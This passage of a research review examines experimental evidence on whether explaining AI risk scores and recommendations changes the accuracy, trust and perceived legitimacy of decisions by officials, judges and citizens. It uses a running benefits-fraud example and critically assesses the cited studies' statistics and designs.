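Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. The article does not identify the university as public, so the admissions officers may not have been public officials. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that rated applicants from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's rating the officers saw. The two ratings differed for 73% of applicants, by two points on average.

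Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher rating raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which rating they saw. That is a little strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 1.07 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower rating, so the higher rating could have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues did not vary explanations, and they deliberately did not define a correct decision, because admissions officers weigh several aims that have no common measure.

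Risk scores also seem to have limited effects in the courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when this improves decisions. The review is not systematic and relies mainly on American studies. It covers how judges respond to recommendations, but does not compare explained recommendations with unexplained ones.

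According to the review, most of the tools in use are older statistical formulas with few inputs. The PSA's weights are whole numbers, so it closely resembles the readable points model for the benefits claim, and a judge could in principle check the calculation by hand. The modest effect of such tools suggests that opaque models are not the main reason judges disregard advice, though only an experiment that varied readability could confirm this.

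### How far do results from lay participants carry over?

The lack of a large effect on trust is the result that generalises best. Hunsicker and colleagues also found no detectable effect of explanations on trust, in a study where most participants were not recruiters. The tasks and explanations were quite different from those in the police experiment, but both results are compatible with no effect or a small one in either direction. The police result also fits the earlier pattern in which explanations do little to raise trust when people can judge the case for themselves.

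Results for particular explanation formats carry over less well to officials. Lay people in Ibrahim and colleagues' pretrial experiment changed their predictions when they saw counterfactuals, and one version helped them when the model was wrong. The judges understood the same kind of explanation but declined to use it. The task may explain part of the difference, because the lay participants only had to estimate a risk, whereas the judges had to decide what to do with a person. The lay result may therefore mislead, since officials have rules about what they may take into account and online workers have no reason to follow them.

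Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies allow a closer comparison because citizens and civil servants did almost the same task. The two groups differed by more than chance would easily explain, both in how they treated algorithmic advice compared with human advice (p of about 0.015, calculated from the published odds ratios) and in how they responded to the Moroccan surname (p of about 0.004). The citizens showed no aversion to the algorithm and some discrimination against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, but neither result carried over to the civil servants. The comparison cannot show that being an official caused the difference, because the scandal came between the surveys. Also, all of the civil servants but only some of the citizens saw the version in which the teacher with the best written evaluation got the lowest score.

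Accountability could make officials rely on AI advice less or more. It may make them more careful with advice they cannot defend, as it did for the Estonian staff, who had to face their clients. But if officials expect more blame for wrongly overriding a score than for following a wrong one, they could find it safer to follow the score. None of these studies varied how much officials had to answer for their decisions, so none measured the size of either effect.

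Subject knowledge probably makes officials better than lay people at catching errors. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child-welfare hotline, whose staff were less likely to follow a score when the system displayed a wrong estimate of the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. An explanation may add less for people who can already catch errors, or it may give them something else to check against what they know. But discretion does not always improve decisions. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

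The lay evidence matters most for accuracy, because none of these studies compared explained with unexplained advice for serving officials on cases with known answers. The pooled effect among lay participants, 0.09 standard deviations, is still the most useful starting point, but its confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty about people like them, so the true effect for caseworkers could lie outside it.

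An agency could test the effect of explanations by running a trial like Grimon and Mills's with an extra group whose scores came with explanations. If explanations added half as much benefit as the score itself did, a comparison of explained with unexplained scores would need about 37,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Colorado county took 17 months to enrol 4,681 children, so enrolling 37,000 at that rate would take about eleven years, and several agencies would have to run the trial together.

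## Do explanations make AI-assisted decisions seem more legitimate?

An agency may want explanations even if they don't improve accuracy, because its officials have to defend their decisions and citizens are affected by them. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision came from a proper and fair process and deserves acceptance, whether or not it is correct. In most experiments on this, citizens trusted decisions more or thought them fairer when they were explained. There is hardly any evidence on whether officials respond the same way.

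### Fair, trusted and correct

Suppose the benefits officer investigates the claim and correctly finds an overpayment, but the claimant learns of it only when her money stops, and nobody answers her calls. She has good reason to call the process unfair. If the officer instead writes to her first and listens to her account of the three moves, but then misreads a payslip, she may well accept the wrong decision that results.

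Researchers call the fairness of the process procedural justice. According to the Justice Speakers Institute, people judging a legal process ask whether it treated them with dignity, whether anyone heard their side, whether the same rules applied to everyone, and whether they could hold the decision-maker to account. An explanation can help with some of these concerns. A letter that gives reasons may show respect, but it doesn't give the claimant a chance to speak.

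Hearings also affect how people see automated decisions. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, describe procedural unfairness as perhaps the most serious objection to machine judges. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, cite their work as evidence that a right to a hearing makes automated decisions seem fairer, and cite another experiment in which human oversight had the same effect. An agency that wants people to accept its decisions therefore has options besides explaining the score.

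Legitimacy also differs from trust in the system. The claimant might believe that the risk score is usually right but still object to a computer picking her out. She might also accept a decision based on a score she distrusts because she can appeal to a person. Questionnaires separate the two only partly. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which had only 58 participants, ratings of procedural fairness and of the decision-maker's trustworthiness correlated at 0.78, so they shared about 60% of their variation.

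The same experiment suggests that explanations mostly affect whether people feel properly informed (informational fairness), and have less effect on whether they consider the process fair (procedural fairness). Which explanation people saw accounted for about 28% of the variation in informational fairness, but only 11% of the variation in procedural fairness. The effect on procedural fairness was no longer clearly significant once the researchers allowed for differences such as gender.

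These survey ratings measure whether citizens accept a decision, not whether it is legitimate in law. Flórez Rojas (2025) argues in *Algocracy in the Judiciary* that legal legitimacy depends on both social acceptance and normative correctness, roughly whether a decision follows the right standards.

### The official who has to defend the decision

Legitimacy is partly a practical matter for the officer, because she must be able to tell the claimant, her manager or a tribunal why she opened the investigation. Judges are in a similar position. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued a position statement this month under which judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use and remain fully accountable for it.

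Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He defended this by saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. This is a good defence, and it doesn't require an explanation of how ChatGPT works. But the benefits officer can't use the same defence for relying on a risk score, because she consults the score when she doesn't know whether the claim contains an overpayment. She can check the records behind the score and her own reasons for acting on it, and an explanation may help her see which records to check.

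Researchers do not appear to have tested whether explanations make AI-assisted decisions seem more legitimate to the officials who make them. The closest evidence is Irish Legal News' *New research explores judicial attitudes to AI*, which describes focus groups with 12 senior British judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. Focus groups can record attitudes, but they do not show what an explanation would change.

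Two studies described earlier are relevant to legitimacy, although neither was designed to measure it. In one, the Estonian employment staff trusted a tool that they could not explain to clients. In the other, the American judges understood the counterfactuals but thought it improper to use them.

### Citizens who receive an explanation

The evidence on citizens is much better. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two representative survey experiments using a mock version of a recommender system that the Dutch police use. In the first (717 people), the researchers explained the procedure, the rationale for the recommendation, or both. Each explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second (1,005 people) tested explanations with specific instructions for getting the result the citizen wanted.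 The researchers conclude that explanations in any form strengthen trust, perhaps because citizens see the government making an effort.

In the survey by Selten and colleagues, by contrast, explanations did not detectably increase Dutch police officers' trust in AI advice. The two results may be compatible, because the citizen experiments were much larger and citizens who know little about police procedure have less information to judge by besides the explanation.

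UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

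| Average rating | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

The 1.40-point rise in cognitive trust is large. The press release gives no standard deviations, but even if the standard deviation were 2 points, which would be high for such a scale, the standardised mean difference would be 0.7. Still, the explanations moved people from distrust to roughly the scale's midpoint of 4, and affective trust stayed below the midpoint. The headline claim that people trust unfavourable decisions once someone explains the AI is therefore too strong.

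The researchers attribute the effect to procedural justice, mainly to respect, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That share is less certain than the effect itself because the researchers controlled who received explanations but not who felt respected. People who already felt better about the court may have rated it higher on both respect and trust.

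People who only imagine losing a case may also react differently from people who have lost one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system.

### Does the content of the explanation matter?

If citizens mainly respond to the effort, an explanation could work without telling them much. Aoki, Tatsumi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Government*, compared four types of explanation in two online experiments with senior officers of Japanese companies. In one, a ministry's algorithm rejected their company's grant application. In the other, the tax authority's algorithm selected the company for an inspection, much like what happens to the benefits claimant.

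Three of the explanation types match formats that the benefits agency could use: feature attributions, similar past cases and counterfactuals. The fourth showed how outcomes were distributed across groups in the training data. Some types improved ratings of the decision's fairness, accuracy and trustworthiness, but none improved the fairness ratings in the tax experiment. The types that helped also varied between the two experiments, so an agency can't reliably use these results to choose a format.

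Participants read a general description of the kind of explanation on offer, not an actual explanation, while the comparison group read that there was none. The experiments therefore show how people react to being told that an authority will explain itself in a certain way. Being told that a ministry gives no explanation could also lower trust by itself, which may account for part of the difference between the groups.

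Henning and Langenbach did give people reasons to read. Their 4,250 participants, representative of adults in Germany up to the age of 69, judged decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. For some participants a human had decided, and for others an automated system had. The researchers also varied the reasons:

- no reasons;
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which is a placebic explanation (it looks like a reason but carries no useful information);
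- the general criteria for the decision;
- the criteria and how they applied to this person;
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another result.

Decisions seemed fairer with reasons about the individual case than with no reasons or with more formal, abstract ones. This counts against the idea that any sign of effort is enough to make a decision seem fair. It doesn't show that the reasons have to be true to have this effect, because the researchers wrote them for the experiment and no actual model was involved.

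Giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. People generally considered automated decisions less fair than human ones, but reasons specific to the individual case helped automated decisions more, and sometimes nearly closed the gap. Much of the apparent benefit of explaining AI may therefore come simply from giving people reasons. An agency whose letters say only that a decision followed the regulations could probably improve them without any explainable-AI software.

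### What fewer appeals mean

Appeals are slow and expensive, but whether the fall in intended appeals in the Dublin study is good news depends on who stops appealing. Suppose that 100 people receive unfavourable decisions, 20 of which are wrong, and that every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds. The figures below are invented.

| | Appeals against right decisions (of 80) | Appeals against wrong decisions (of 20) | Total appeals | Errors left standing |
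|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 | 8 |
| Reassuring explanation | 32 | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| Informative explanation | 24 | 16 | 40 | 4 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a third, so an agency that counted only appeals could not tell them apart. Compared with no explanation, the reassuring one leaves 50% more errors, while the informative one leaves half as many.

The Dublin results do not separate people who deserved to lose from people who did not, so they cannot show which row is closer to the truth. The effect of the process explanation is concerning. It described how the AI worked in general, so people could not use it to judge whether the court had made a mistake in their own case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the outcome explanation did (0.93). People may reasonably appeal less once they learn that a system is generally reliable,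 but those who do not appeal a wrong decision lose their chance to have it corrected.

### Do agencies owe people reasons anyway?

If agencies owe people reasons, the weak results on accuracy do not settle whether agencies should give explanations. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* sets out several theories of why someone should be able to contest a decision made with AI. On a utilitarian view, contesting is useful because it corrects errors. On other views, it also respects the person's dignity, either as a rational agent who can assess and answer reasons, or as a community member whose standing depends partly on how the community's institutions treat her.

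These theories disagree about whether to keep giving explanations that correct nothing. Suppose the benefits agency sent letters explaining every referral for a year, and no score changed as a result. A utilitarian might stop the letters and spend the money on more caseworkers, unless the letters did some other good. Someone who bases the duty to explain on dignity would keep sending them, because the claimant is still a person who can ask why officials are going through her bank statements.

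The usual reply is that an explanation weakens accountability if it wins acceptance without exposing errors. The claimant stops asking questions, and the agency can cite her silence as evidence that its process is fair. This is a good objection to reassuring explanations, but not to the duty to give reasons. If the agency owes her reasons because she can answer them, they have to be the reasons that actually determined the decision. A fluent letter that blames her low rent when the address changes made the difference would lead her to contest a reason the agency didn't rely on. The dignity argument therefore doesn't support explanations that are merely plausible.

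Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know what the system is for and how the authority uses it, as well as how it weighs its inputs. A claimant whose letter lists "undeclared income +15" may think the agency has already found her guilty. If the letter adds that the score only selects claims for a closer look, she knows she can still send in her payslips.

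*Enabling contestation* (2026), a dissertation on AI in the courts of the European Union, Brazil and China, goes further, arguing that courts should take technical and organisational measures while developing a system to prepare for challenges, rather than treat the right to an explanation as purely procedural. For the benefits agency, this could mean storing the records and the model version behind each score. Without them, it might be unable to answer faithfully when a claimant asks for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

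### When people object to the system itself

Some people reject a decision because they object to the policy behind it, and explaining the score more clearly may do little to change their minds. In their analysis *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) of Delft University of Technology argue that the response to an explanation depends on how politically contested a decision is and how much it affects people.

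| | Small effect on people | Large effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Little political conflict | Few people want an explanation. | People may accept the outcome, though those who lose may complain and make the issue political. |
| Much political conflict | People suspect even minor decisions. | People are likely to distrust the explanation, however good it is. |

One of their three cases is close to the benefits officer's work. SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, combined personal data from several public agencies and marked whole neighbourhoods as potentially fraudulent. The government could have explained why it selected a neighbourhood, for instance because residents had low incomes and expensive cars. But critics objected that anyone could become a suspect, which they said breached the presumption of innocence. Explaining the selection would only have confirmed what they objected to.

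The second case is a British system that sorted immigration applications by how much scrutiny they needed. Each decision might look acceptable with its own explanation, even though the system moved some groups' applications through faster than others'. An applicant could not see that pattern in the reasons for her own case. The third case, American software that predicts reoffending, raised a similar worry about race.

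De Bruijn and colleagues chose these cases because explanation had failed in them, so the cases cannot show how often it fails. They also classify all three as having much conflict and a large effect partly because of the controversy that followed, so their scheme describes past disputes better than it predicts new ones. Their claim that people in such cases will always find an argument for distrust goes beyond the evidence. Explanations raised the Dublin participants' trust even after they had imagined a serious loss, though an imagined court case involves no public campaign against the system.

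A British survey experiment gives some support to the idea that people can object to the system as a whole. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, described the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions to respondents. When the description stressed efficiency, people trusted government more but felt that citizens had less control. When it stressed that people could not understand the AI's decisions, could not challenge them, or could not easily do without the system, both trust and perceived control fell sharply. A better explanation could address the first worry, but the other two require a working appeal process and enough staff to decide claims without the score.

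De Bruijn and colleagues suggest that officials should explain the decision rather than explain the AI. In the American case, judges had to justify departing from the software's recommendation, but not following it. Under the proposal, they would have to give reasons either way, and "the score was high" would not be enough. The benefits officer would have to write that she is investigating because of the undeclared income, and that she has disregarded the moves because the council arranged them. This could make her examine the score more critically, and it would give the claimant something specific to dispute. But De Bruijn and colleagues did not test the idea, and an officer with forty claims a day might copy the system's explanation into the letter.

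## Why can trust rise while accuracy does not?

Trust can rise without accuracy improving if an explanation makes people more willing to follow an AI's advice but no better at noticing when it is wrong. The extra right and wrong decisions then roughly cancel out, consistent with the accuracy formula given earlier. Researchers have suggested at least six reasons why people might respond this way to explanations. The reasons overlap but need different remedies, since an officer who skips the file needs different help from one who reads it and gives weight to the wrong facts.

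### Explanations make the case for the AI's answer

An explanation usually presents evidence for the AI's output, whether that output is right or wrong. If the evidence looks persuasive either way, people will accept more right advice and more wrong advice. In the best-known demonstration, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave 1,626 online workers one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

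In most earlier experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI did about as well as people did alone. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, they also paid an extra bonus to participants who got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

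One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually highlighted words that had influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, people who saw the answer and confidence 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words 88%. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, even when a researcher had prepared the explanations by hand.

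Average accuracy stayed flat, but behaviour changed. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Each participant judged 50 reviews, of which the AI got 42 right and 8 wrong. If explanations persuaded someone to accept one more right answer and one more wrong one, their score would stay the same, but they would follow right advice 2.4 percentage points more often and wrong advice 12.5 points more often. An agency that looked only at accuracy would not notice this change unless the model became less reliable.

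A review that began with praise and ended with criticism shows how trust can rise while accuracy does not. A reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop there and miss the criticism. In a pilot, also highlighting evidence for the other answer seemed to weaken this effect.

The book reviews were an exception: when the AI was wrong about them, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were so obvious that participants, who learned the right answer after each review, began to discount its advice. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and they did not test whether the difference between right and wrong outputs was significant. They also did not ask participants how much they trusted the AI, so the experiment is evidence about reliance,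 not stated trust.

### People set aside what the AI does not know

An official can often improve on a model's output because she knows something the model lacks, such as why the council moved a claimant three times. An explanation of the output doesn't include that knowledge, and reading it may lead her to give what she knows less weight. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 online participants who decided which job applicants to hire. About six in ten had some hiring experience.

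Participants first studied ten past decisions. In the next 20 cases, they and the AI both had the applicant's ratings for education and experience. In the 20 cases after that, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. In every case, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, and they earned money for each correct decision. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a brief or a longer text explaining the AI's reasoning.

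| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participants have an extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra fact (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When participants had a fact the AI lacked, seeing the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with it by about four points (p < 0.001). The length of the reasoning made little difference to agreement. The extra fact made all three groups more accurate, but the two groups that saw reasoning improved less than the group that saw none (p = 0.042 for the brief text and 0.002 for the longer one).

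"Crowds out" is a strong term for this, because people who read the longer text still got more than four fifths of the benefit of the extra fact, and four points of agreement is less than one decision in 20.

A smaller gain can also come from higher accuracy at the start rather than lower accuracy later. Chen and colleagues calculated the gain by subtracting accuracy in the first 20 cases from accuracy in the second 20, and they report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20, when following the AI was a good idea. If the longer text raised accuracy by 2 points in the first 20 cases, for example, the 3.2-point difference in gains would mean that it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points in the second 20.

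In the paper's title, "trust" means the agreement rate. Chen and colleagues asked participants about their trust in AI only before the task, to check that the groups were similar, so the experiment does not show whether the reasoning changed participants' stated trust.

Participants also saw the AI's reasoning only after the researchers had used a language model to condense it. For the longer version, the researchers asked for three reasons that supported the final decision. This probably removed most of the doubts and false starts that might have warned a reader. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the polished paragraphs an agency might show its officers than about a model's raw reasoning.

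### The mere presence of an explanation can reassure

In a 1970s psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if told that the person was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if told that the person had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

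Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real ones, which described what the app calculated from the mother's details and how certain the results were.

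Of the ten people who saw no explanations, two agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations, which give no real information, agreed, as did all ten who saw real explanations. Eight of the ten who saw placebic explanations also agreed that these had made the algorithm's workings more understandable. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did, although they knew that the mother disliked it.

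Groups of ten are too small to support a firm conclusion, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without statistical tests. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as zero versus four about 9% of the time. One of the placebic texts also contained a substantive claim, that the recommended meal would give the best result, although the reason offered was empty (the algorithm had calculated it). Seven of the ten people who saw this text mentioned the better result when they discussed their choice.

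*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment with explanations that sounded informative but were made up. Eighty online participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw an AI's predictions, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Half of the participants also read a fluent reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a line of the lyrics that the researchers picked at random.

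Some of the AI's reasons praised the singer's delivery, although participants had read that the AI worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out the contradiction. People who read the reasons reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 without reasons. But they switched to the AI's answer no more often, in about 8% of disagreements in both groups. The differences were not statistically significant, and only 31 people answered the trust questions. If the pattern is real, there is a simpler way for trust to rise without accuracy, because people may say they trust a system more and still make decisions as before.

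A bad explanation can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an AI that classified images and explained each answer. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated the AI's accuracy. The nutrition app's explanations may have had a different effect because few people can check a calorie calculation, while anyone can compare an explanation with a picture. In the German experiment on official decisions, a decision also seemed less fair when it was explained by a statement that it followed the regulations than when it was explained by reasons about the individual case. Empty explanations may therefore reassure people mainly when those people have nothing to check the explanations against.

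*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim, but its readers were not people. Following up their study of explanations written by language models, the researchers tested whether such explanations helped readers with five tasks involving forecasts of a household's electricity use. These included estimating how far off a forecast was, working out how it would change with different inputs, and spotting inputs unlike those the forecasting model had learned from. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task, and when readers had to spot unfamiliar inputs, they seemed to make unreliable forecasts harder to identify. The researchers also report that the mere presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content.

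The two language models that had written the texts also made all 2,730 judgements, standing in for non-expert readers. The experiments do not show that human readers would react in the same way. Even for the models, the effect on confidence was not consistent. In the first task, adding the text to the attributions and performance figures changed average confidence from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Most of the overall rise in confidence had come from the figures. The paper is a reason to run the same tests with people, but it is not evidence on whether explanations reassure them.

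### Reading the explanation instead of checking the case

Time spent on an explanation may reduce the time a person spends on the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eye-tracking glasses. The 16 participants worked at a hospital, 12 of them as ward managers or assistant ward managers who plan nurses' shifts. They knew the subject and were used to answering for such decisions, so they resemble the benefits officer more than online workers do.

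Each participant accepted or declined six suggested changes to a month's shift plan. They did this once with a short explanation under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without, in random order. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations replaced some of the participants' own checking.

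Part of this change is unavoidable, because the explanations added text to the suggestions area, and a larger share of time there leaves a smaller share for everything else. The times in seconds give the inference some support. Participants looked at the screen's three main areas for about 162 seconds on average in both versions, but they spent about 20 fewer seconds on the plan when the explanations were shown. However, individual times varied so much that the researchers do not treat the drop in seconds as reliable.

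Participants who looked at the plan less could also have been working more efficiently. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" can go straight to counting the nurses on that shift, without working out what the suggestion is for. To tell efficiency from neglect, the researchers would have had to include some bad suggestions and see whether participants missed more of them when given explanations. They did not mark decisions as right or wrong, so the study has no result on accuracy.

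The study also found no rise in trust, so there was no rise that reduced checking could explain. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Several said in interviews that the explanations had increased their trust, so asking people directly would have given a more favourable result than comparing their ratings. With 16 participants, the study could reliably detect only fairly large changes.

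An agency could look for the same behaviour without special glasses if its case system recorded which documents officers open. It would be a warning sign if officers opened the council's letters less often after they started seeing explanations, especially in claims where the letters mattered.

### Explanations change which facts people weigh

An explanation describes how a model weighed the facts, but people may take it as evidence of how much the facts matter. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned*, a working paper that preceded the investment-game article in Haag's review. Participants saw up to ten personal characteristics of a borrower and chose whether to keep ten units of money or invest them. Investing returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so it paid off on average only when the chance of repayment was above one half.

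Bauer and colleagues first recorded how participants invested and which characteristics they considered important. Participants then made a series of investments with an AI's predictions, and some also saw a LIME bar chart of how each characteristic had contributed to the prediction. Afterwards, the researchers recorded both again. They could separate the effect of the charts from that of the predictions by comparing the changes in the two groups.

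People who saw the charts changed how they weighed the borrowers' characteristics to match what the charts showed. They also changed their beliefs about which characteristics mattered, but unevenly, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. The police officers similarly trusted advice more when it matched their own view. How far participants revised their beliefs also depended on how much they trusted the AI's predictions to be accurate.

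Learning from a model in this way can be useful. If a new officer overrates the importance of address changes and the model weighs them correctly, copying the model will improve her decisions. But a chart like this is a local explanation, and the weight of a characteristic can differ from one case to the next. An officer who sees "+10 for address changes" on a claim with undeclared income may add the same ten points to a claim without undeclared income, although address changes alone added only four in the second model described at the start.

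Trust could also rise without accuracy improving if an officer comes to weigh the factors in a claim as the model does. She will then agree with the model more often, and she may take each agreement as confirmation that it works. But agreement is weak evidence when she and the model make the same errors, and the agency then loses part of the benefit of having a person review the claim.

This last step goes beyond what the working paper shows. Its main results concern how people weigh information and what they believe, and a change in how people weigh information can make their decisions better or worse. Haag's summary of the later article, however, reports that attributions sometimes led people to follow wrong predictions. The researchers give a bank's loan officer as an example of who might use such explanations, but their participants were playing an online game.

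### Trust in the AI's competence, and responsibility

People may also check advice less because they think the AI is competent, or because they feel it is partly responsible for the outcome. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas with 200 online participants. For each of 12 used cars, participants judged whether it was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. A random 102 also saw a SHAP chart of the features behind the AI's answer. After the last car, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcomes.

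The researchers counted how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI, and how often they did the reverse. They then fitted a statistical model in which explanations make the AI seem more transparent, and transparency affects wrong switches both directly and through trust and responsibility:

−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173 (total)

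The direct coefficient is negative, meaning that among people who considered the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer wrong switches, as designers of explanations hope. But people who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, which was associated with more wrong switches. This indirect link was stronger than the direct one, so the total coefficient is positive. Neither trust nor responsibility had a significant effect on switches from wrong answers to right ones.

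If this is a chain of causes, it would explain very well how trust can rise without accuracy. But the researchers randomly assigned only the charts, not trust or the sense of responsibility, and measured both after the task, so the causes could run the other way. Someone who has just accepted the AI's answer for several cars may call it competent to justify having done so.

The charts were randomly assigned, and their effects were much smaller. Having a chart correlated at 0.097 with trust in the AI's competence and at 0.105 with wrong switches. With 200 people, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The correlation with trust corresponds to a standardised mean difference (SMD) of about 0.19, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.47. In the statistical model, charts had a modest effect on perceived transparency (0.192). Multiplying this by the total above gives 0.033, so the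 whole chain from chart to wrong switch is very weak. The large coefficients describe differences between people who perceived the AI differently, and the charts explain little of that variation.

The AI was also wrong about half of the cars. The original model was right 98% of the time, but Matschak and colleagues altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes, so that it gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers. No agency would knowingly use a system that does no better than chance. On average, participants switched to a wrong answer about 1.0 times and to a right one about 0.6 times, so this AI's advice slightly lowered their accuracy, with or without charts.

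### Which mechanisms could affect officials?

Experiments with people solidly support only some of these mechanisms. Randomized experiments show that a text supporting the AI's answer can raise agreement even when people know that the AI lacks an important fact, and that attributions can change how people weigh information. Bansal and colleagues' results, and those for written explanations in the student dropout experiment, suggest that explanations also increase agreement with wrong answers in some tasks.

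Small experiments suggest that an empty explanation reassures people. The claim that people use explanations instead of checking is inferred from where 16 people looked. The claim that trust and a sense of responsibility make people switch wrongly is inferred from questionnaires, and the randomized part of the car experiment gives it little support.

None of these experiments tested public officials deciding about citizens, so their relevance to the benefits officer is a matter of judgement. The most serious risk for an agency is probably that officials stop using their own knowledge, because an official who ignores what the model lacks adds little to it. Chen and colleagues told participants exactly which fact the AI was missing. An officer often has to work this out herself, and a fluent paragraph about income and address changes may seem to cover every relevant fact. But a letter from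 the council is harder to overlook than a rating from 1 to 5, and she may have to mention the letter when she explains her decision to the claimant.

An officer with forty claims a day has a strong reason to treat a clear two-sentence explanation as a summary of the file, and she may not read the file itself. She will seldom learn which errors she missed as a result. She will also see the same few factors in explanations for months, so her sense of what is suspicious could gradually shift further than participants' did in a single online session.

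Officials may be less easily persuaded than online workers by an explanation that merely sounds plausible, at least when they know the subject well. In the Dutch police experiment, the reasons sounded plausible to officers but had no detectable effect on their trust. An explanation is more likely to reassure an officer without good reason when the file on a claim contains little to compare it with.

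Unlike the participants who judged used cars, the officer has her name on the decision and must answer for it, which should make her less inclined to treat it as the AI's. But an explanation could also make her more tempted to follow a score for fear of blame, because she can point to a printed copy in the file if the investigation finds nothing.

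## When do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

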